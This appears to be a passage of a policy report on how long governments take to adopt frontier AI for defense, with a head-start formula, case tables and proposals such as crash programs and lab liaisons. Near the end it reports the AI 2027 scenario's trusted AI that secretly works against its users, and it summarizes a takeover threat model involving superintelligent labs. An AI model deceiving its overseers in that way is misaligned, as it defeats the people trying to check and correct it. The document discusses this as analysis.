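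Ukraine also used Delta, its digital battlefield map, before formally approving it. Volunteers and soldiers began building it after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and troops were using it in 2022, but the government did not adopt it until February 2023. In December 2022, Ukraine's cybersecurity agency warned that hackers were sending Delta's users fake messages to infect their computers. The Pentagon's long security checks are meant to prevent such attacks, but a country fighting for its survival may reasonably accept more risk.

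### How far can these cases be compared?

A blank cell in the table means there is no confirmed date.

| Case | Need recognized | Contract | First use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: chatbots for Pentagon staff | Mid-2023 | June and July 2025 | December 2025 | 1.1 million users by February 2026 |
| China: DeepSeek for defense work | | By October 2025 | By May 2025, at a design institute | |
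| NATO: Maven | About September 2024 | March 2025 | Planned by mid-May 2025 | |
| Britain: early access for testing | By June 2023 | None, access is voluntary | By June 2024 | |
| Israel: commercial AI in wartime | October 2023 | Before the war | | By March 2024 |
| Ukraine: Delta | After 2014 | None at first, volunteers built it | By 2022 | By 2025 |

This table does not support a ranking of the six governments. Delta began as a shared map, not a language model, and Britain's institute does not use models for ordinary government work. The starting points differ too. NATO counted from a written requirement, while the American row begins when a task force started studying the technology. Governments also prefer to announce their successes, so slow or failed projects may be missing.

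NATO took six months to go from requirement to contract. The Pentagon took the same time over a fairly similar interval, from its task force's qualified approval to OpenAI's award, so NATO was no faster at this stage. The difference came earlier, during the task force's roughly 18 months of study, and later, when the Pentagon needed at least five more months to put a model on GenAI.mil.

Israel reached wide use fastest, in five months. This fits the pattern of Maven, where earlier preparation allowed quick adoption. We can't tell from this case whether Israel would have been as fast in peacetime.

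### Renting a foreign model or running an open one

Most governments have no frontier lab to work with. They can still do well if Jeffrey Ding is right about the value of spreading a technology. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's AI Index, which put AI adoption at 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 28% in the United States. Bego (2026) argues in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that smaller countries are better placed to spread AI and find uses for it than to build the most advanced models.

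A small country's defense ministry that rents a model from an American lab to summarize reports can have the newest version on the day of release, at least for unclassified work. But the lab or the US government can end the service. After the US directive of June 12, 2026, a foreign ministry that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it for 19 days. A ministry may also be unwilling to send secrets to a foreign company's servers.

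If the ministry downloads an open-weight model instead, nobody can switch off its copy, and the ministry can run it on an isolated network. But it has to wait for a good enough open model, which usually arrives some months after the best closed one. When a lab restricts its best model, however, downloading an open model can be faster. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A government that Anthropic had not given access to Mythos Preview could therefore get similar abilities by downloading Zhipu's model.

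Open models create a different kind of dependence. Many of the best are Chinese, and the committee warns that they may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. It also reports that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committee's Republican leaders want American agencies and contractors to avoid Chinese models, so they have reason to stress the dangers. But any country that relies on another's labs does risk being unable to get the next model, even though it would keep the one it has.

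Running a model also takes chips and engineers. For example, if a server and its staff cost $400,000 a year and a rented model costs $10 per million tokens, the two options cost the same at 40 billion tokens a year, or about 110 million a day. About 440 heavy users would reach that total at 250,000 tokens each per day. A smaller office would save money by renting, and a large ministry might save by running its own model.

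The ministry could rent a model for public documents, where a 19-day interruption would be a nuisance, and run an open one for secret reports and any work that must continue in a crisis. It would have to test and maintain both, which would be hard for a country with few AI engineers.

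## When does the delay cancel the lead, and what could shorten it?

A slow government whose lab is ahead can still be the first to use a new AI capability if the rival government is just as slow. It loses the lead only if it takes longer than the rival government to adopt the capability, and the difference is greater than its lab's lead.

### The head start

Suppose that on January 1 an American lab finishes a model that can find flaws in military software. The US government starts using it in real work C months later, so C is its conversion lag. A rival's lab reaches the same ability L months after the American lab, and the rival's government needs another R months to put it to use. The rival therefore starts L + R months after January 1. The time that the American government has the capability to itself is the difference between the two starting dates:

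W = L + R − C

If the American lab is seven months ahead, the US government takes 12 months and the rival's government takes six, then W = 7 + 6 − 12 = 1 month. If the lab is only three months ahead, W is −3 months. The rival's soldiers then get the capability three months before American soldiers do, even though an American company had it first.

| Lab's lead (L) | Own lag (C) | Rival's lag (R) | Head start (W) |
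|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | −3 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| None | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |

When the two governments are equally slow, the United States keeps its lab's whole lead, whether both take six months or a year. It loses one month of that lead for each month it is slower than its rival. A government that is faster than its rival can get ahead even if its lab has no lead, as in the last row.

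If the lead over China is six months, the upper end of American experts' August estimate, the US government can take almost six months longer than China's to put AI to use and still do so first. China's published tenders don't reveal R, so outsiders can't calculate W for the actual race.

The American lag, C, depends heavily on which lab is in front. Suppose L and R are both six months, the lab releases its model at once, and staff need four months after approval to make real use of it. If the lab is already on the Pentagon's network and approval takes two months, C and W are both six months. If the lab is new to the network and approval takes seven months, C is 11 months and W is one.

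### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes only one capability and a government wants many, so officials would have to work out W separately for each use. Because agencies can adopt hacking tools much faster than weapons, the United States could have a head start in hacking but none in weapons.

The formula also assumes that nobody steals or copies the model. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers, which only requires being able to send questions to the better model. In *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, warns that a rival could copy a model before the Pentagon finishes building it into its systems. Elbaum cites Anthropic's accusation that Chinese labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests.

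He thinks distillation probably explains a significant part of China's progress, because China has about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States has about three quarters. He accepts that distillation's exact contribution is hard to measure. In the first example, W falls from 1 to −2 if a rival copies the model after four months instead of developing its own after seven.

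A third assumption is that both governments want the same capability and try equally hard to get it. But a rival that sees a new tool work in a war may hurry to copy it, which shortens R.

Finally, W is only a number of months, and how useful a month is depends on what a government does with it. One month may be enough to break into a rival's networks, but it is far too short to rebuild a navy.

### How far the state falls behind its own labs

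A government that adopts new models as slowly as its rival does not fall behind that rival, but it still falls behind its own country's labs. By the doubling formula used earlier, the length of the tasks that the newest models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(C/T) during a lag of C months, where T is the doubling time in months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, cites METR's later finding that T had shortened from seven months to four from 2024 onward. Over the 203-day delay in bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.9 if T is seven and 3.2 if it is four.

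In a fast takeoff, AI systems do much of the research on their successors, so progress speeds up sharply. T then shrinks, but C may not, because officials still need the same time to review a system and staff still need time to learn it.

| Doubling time (T) | Gap after 203 days |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.9 times |
| 4 months | 3.2 times |
| 2 months | 10 times |
| 1 month | About 100 times |

In *AI 2027*, a fictional lab called OpenBrain has an AI as good as the best human programmers in March 2027 and one better than any human AI researcher by August. If an agency began a 203-day approval process for the first AI in mid-March, it would get that AI in early October. By then, the lab's AI would be making a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

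Faster progress also makes each month of one government's lead over another matter more. If both keep installing new models with the same lags, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(W/T) times as long as the rival's can, where W is the head start and T is the time it takes for task length to double. A one-month head start gives a factor of 1.1 when T is seven months and 2 when T is one month. For a three-month head start, the factors are 1.3 and 8.

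Even a government that received every model on the day it was finished could have trouble keeping up. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced by a century, but the US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, which are meant to stay hidden for decades. Giving officers better models would not change the submarines already under construction.

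Pruet and colleagues also explain why sudden gains could make war more likely. A country has little reason to attack if it expects AI to help its rival gradually, but it may prefer to strike first if it expects AI to give the rival a decisive advantage all at once. A long conversion lag could increase this risk, because the trailing country would know what the leader's lab had achieved while there was still time to stop the leader's army from using it.

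### Who holds power in the meantime?

During the lag, the lab has the model and decides who else may use it, while the state has the law, the police and the army, and can stop a release, as it did with Fable 5 on June 12. In the dispute over Claude, too, each side could deny the other something more easily than get what it wanted.

A government can block only what it knows about. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. But OpenBrain counts only outside use as deployment, so the British learn nothing about the models it uses internally. The American government is better informed, but only about 50 officials and 200 of the lab's researchers know what the best model can do. The lab briefs the White House because it considers the executive branch the only body able to stop it. The scenario's footnotes describe Congress and the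 courts as too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to do so.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the head of a private lab with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, might be able to overthrow the US government. He compares giving a private lab head that power to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal.

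A lab today needs electricity, chips, bank accounts and employees, and the state can interfere with all of them. Employees can also refuse to take part in a coup, though Aschenbrenner points out that this check would weaken once AI had replaced most of them. If the lab's models are only two or three times ahead of the government's, the lab has a commercial advantage but no military force. If they are 100 times ahead, officials may be unable to tell whether the lab's account of its system is true, and their legal power to shut it down will be less useful if they don't know when to use it.

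### Crash programs and emergency powers

A government can shorten the lag by treating the need for a technology as an emergency. The Pentagon did this in 2007 with mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of a buried bomb. At the time, homemade bombs caused about 70% of American combat casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan.

| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
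| February 2005 | Marine commanders urgently request better protected vehicles | – |
| November 2006 | The Pentagon approves the requirement and invites bids | 21 |
| February 2007 | The Navy approves production | 24 |
| May 2007 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes it the Pentagon's most important purchase | 27 |
| July 2008 | Troops have about 6,600 vehicles | 41 |

Once the program had approval, it moved fast. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) reports that the Marine Corps signed contracts with nine companies for vehicles based on existing designs, and ordered thousands before it had finished testing them. Gates approved a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to put a program's contracts ahead of those without it. The Pentagon also paid to expand steel and tire production.

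The vehicles arrived without radios or bomb-jamming equipment, so installers had to add them. The first ten vehicles waited almost two weeks at a government workshop in South Carolina before work began, and the work took another two weeks. By March 2008, the whole process took less than ten days on average, including less than two for installation.

But the Pentagon had spent two years getting to that point. *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni, 2010) notes that the US military ordered similar vehicles for the Iraqi army in May 2006, and that the first arrived 90 days after the contract. The technology was available, but American planners wanted lighter vehicles for a more mobile force.

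An emergency program for AI could give a model priority for chips on secret networks, security reviewers and background investigators. If it cut C from 12 months to six, W in the first example would rise from one month to seven. But if leaders took six months to declare the emergency, the gain would disappear.

The main objection to relying on crash programs is that their success may be hard to repeat. Gansler and colleagues credit the vehicles' success to press attention, pressure from Congress and Gates's personal involvement, and doubt that the Pentagon could do it again without serious reform. They recommend a permanent organization with its own budget for urgent purchases. Officials may also disagree for months about whether a new AI model matters, whereas the purpose of a vehicle is obvious.

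By buying the vehicles before testing was complete, the Pentagon risked having to repair thousands of them, and the Army ended up with vehicles from five manufacturers to maintain. Engineers can often fix a weak axle later, but they can't undo the leak if an AI model reveals a secret source's name.

Emergency powers can also help the lab more than they help the government's own users. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act to take data centers from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. This might lengthen L, but a soldier would still have to wait for an approved system.

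Pruet and colleagues propose measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between deciding to use a country's computers for a national purpose and having that capacity ready. A government could rehearse the mobilization before a crisis to find out which step takes longest.

### State control of the lab

Aschenbrenner expects a more drastic solution. In 2024 he predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. The labs could work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it and the cloud companies, so he does not think the project requires nationalization.

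He mainly argues that a private company can't protect a superintelligent model from Chinese spies, and that elected governments should control the most powerful weapons. His plan would also shorten conversion, because the researchers would already have clearances and could build the model on a secure network. The government would not have to negotiate terms of use for each new version.

Aschenbrenner's essay contains the best objection to his argument: "I'm not confident that a government project would be competent". His account of the atomic bomb supports that doubt. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and then got only $6,000. American officials later ignored a British report from March 1941 that concluded a bomb was feasible. The full effort began in December 1941, more than two years after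 Einstein's warning. A government that takes over a lab could face a similar delay before the takeover does any good.

Taking control could also slow the lab down. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (2025), political scientists Andrea Johansen and Andreas Kruck describe this problem. A state wants to control the private experts it depends on, but tighter control weakens the expertise it needs. In their history of autonomous weapons, the US government moved from working with companies to regulating them lightly, then tried to build its own capacity, and later imposed stricter rules. They expect such changes to continue because no arrangement gives a government both full control and the best expertise.

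Under the formula, state control helps only if it cuts C by more than it cuts L. Suppose a takeover halves the government's lag from 12 months to six, but foreign researchers leave and the lab's lead falls from seven months to two. W rises only from one month to two. If the lead disappears, W falls to zero. The president's advisers in *AI 2027* similarly warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs."

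Forecasters are divided over how likely a government project is. Participants in a three-hour workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave a 34% chance that a US government project would be the first to reach a milestone called AIR-10, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. If a government project did get there first, they put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the system at 46%.

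A partnership with allies might spread the power more widely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led project with allied governments and companies, which would start with a pilot and gradually absorb other projects. He argues it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by big companies, but he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. More partners would also have to agree on each use, so the plan is better suited to sharing power than to shortening the delay.

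### Officials inside the labs

The government could leave the labs in private hands and send its own people to work there. Elbaum proposes that the CDAO station liaisons in frontier labs, where they would learn about new capabilities months before release. If they saw a breakthrough, the Pentagon would negotiate a period in which only the US military could use the model. The National Security Council would give legal cover for delaying the release, and the Pentagon would pay the lab an "overmatch premium" to make up for lost sales.

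Early knowledge would cut C by letting engineers prepare contracts, chips and data before the model was ready. Exclusive access could also lengthen L, but only against a rival that copies the model rather than developing its own. Suppose the lab releases a model one month after finishing it and the rival copies it two months later. L is then three months, and with C at 12 months and R at six, W is −3 months. If the lab waits three more months before release, L rises to six months and W to zero. If the liaisons' warnings also cut C to eight months, W rises to four months.

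During an exclusive military period, the lab would lose money and perhaps staff while competitors kept selling their models. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a three-month delay would cost the lab $3 billion, more than the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for Maven and its related platform. Elbaum cites Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a sign that labs will accept delays. But Anthropic gave companies that model so they could repair their software, and an exclusive military period would keep it from them.

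Critics also doubt that the head start would last, because a rival can start copying a new model within days of its release by sending it hundreds of thousands of questions. Elbaum replies that labs release new models every four to six months, so the United States would already be launching the next one by the time its rival had deployed a copy. That argument holds only if the Pentagon also puts new models into use that quickly. If it takes 12 months, the labs will have released two or three newer models before soldiers use the first.

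The liaisons are worth having even without exclusive access. They would cost little, would not delay a release, and could tell network engineers which chips and connections the next model will need. Labs would have to trust them with trade secrets, and the government would have to let them share what they learn with the people doing the preparation.

### AI that does the paperwork

Much of the conversion lag is time spent reading, writing and checking, which current models do well. A model could draft the evidence for a security authorization, turn old files into searchable text, or compare a new model's answers with thousands of earlier ones.

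On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), an AI system built by the Air Force that helps officials decide how highly to classify information. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a small-scale version must start within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for original decisions about what to classify. Hundreds of officials now make those decisions with outdated software.

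The possible time saving is large. The Pentagon has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need almost 4.7 million hours, or about 2,600 working years, to get through it. Overclassification also slows AI itself, because an analyst's library can't include reports she isn't cleared to read.

But AI could also make mistakes faster. If it misjudged 1% of the backlog, 1.4 million pages would have the wrong label. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that much of the information is probably not very sensitive, but that the system could release something secret without anyone noticing. A rival could also piece together a secret from several documents that are harmless on their own. And people may stop checking the AI's decisions. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that military staff may defer too readily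 to algorithmic recommendations.

A sensible pilot would let AI decide the easy cases and send doubtful ones to a person. Officials could also have people recheck a random sample of the easy cases to measure how often the system is wrong before giving it more authority.

As with targeting, AI can't remove the time people spend deciding. Suppose eight months of a 12-month lag are paperwork and engineering, and four are decisions and waiting. If AI does the paperwork and engineering four times as fast, they take two months and the total lag falls to six. Even infinitely fast AI would save only two more months.

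The rival can use AI in the same way. If AI halves both governments' lags, C falls from 12 months to six and R from six to three, so W in the first example rises from one month to four. The slower government gains more because it has more delay to remove. But a new system that speeds up security approvals has to get its own approval first.

### Will governments be slow or fast?

The dispute over how quickly governments will use AI is part of a wider dispute about how new technologies spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people and organizations need to adopt those products. A sudden improvement in a model speeds up only the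 first of these.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having spotted the illness first. Such errors are hard to find before a tool is in use, which gives hospitals reason to adopt new tools slowly.

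Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users. A 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They argue that much of an organization's knowledge is not written down, so an AI can't learn the job just by reading.

*AI 2027* describes a much faster change. Late in 2026, bureaucracy still slows the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models. In 2027, the models' growing abilities and fear of China remove most of the obstacles. Lab employees get security clearances within two months, and government representatives join a committee that oversees the company. In the scenario's darker ending, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk directly to a superhuman AI by December 2027, and special copies handle secret information on secure computers. Most people with access use it for hours every day.

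AI 2027 describes one possible future, and 2027 was its forecasters' most likely year but not their median. In July 2025, they moved their median for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. Users in the scenario adopt AI quickly and trust it because its advice is so good, but it secretly works against them. A government that removed every delay would lose the time in which it might discover such a problem.

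| Recent evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT took 203 days to reach GenAI.mil | Slow adoption, and the scenario's slow start in late 2026 |
| A company employee waits 243 days on average for a Top Secret clearance | Slow adoption, since the scenario needs two months |
| A quarter of American businesses use AI | Slow adoption |
| GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users within two months | Fast access, but not necessarily much use |
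| The NSA was trying Mythos within about two weeks | Fast adoption by a small expert group |
| Maven used Claude in a war about 15 months after Palantir announced it | Fast adoption in dangerous work, after years of preparation |

Claude's use in the Iran war is the hardest of these cases for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Choosing targets is extremely dangerous work, yet the Pentagon did not wait decades to use Claude for it. One reason may be that the safety limits they describe often come from outside regulators, such as the US agency that approves medical devices. The Pentagon sets many of its own rules and can waive them. Their view still fits Maven's long history, and the trust some staff reportedly put in Maven before the Minab strike resembles the case of the sepsis tool.

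Some people in defense also think adoption is the main obstacle. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The two forecasts differ partly because they are about different numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a whole economy, in which millions of workers have to change their habits. The scenario needs only a few hundred powerful officials to start asking an AI for advice, which they can do without reorganizing their departments. A few hundred hackers with a better model could likewise give a country an advantage while the rest of its government worked as before. Slow adoption is much more likely in logistics or shipbuilding, where far more people would have to change how they work.

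The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on large organizations and *AI 2027* on small expert groups. None of that evidence involves a model that can do most of the integration itself. A good test would be to give a new model to an office with no equivalent of Maven's platform and no clean data. If the model could organize the office's files, connect its software and take over whole tasks within a few months of approval, the case for decades of delay would be much weaker.
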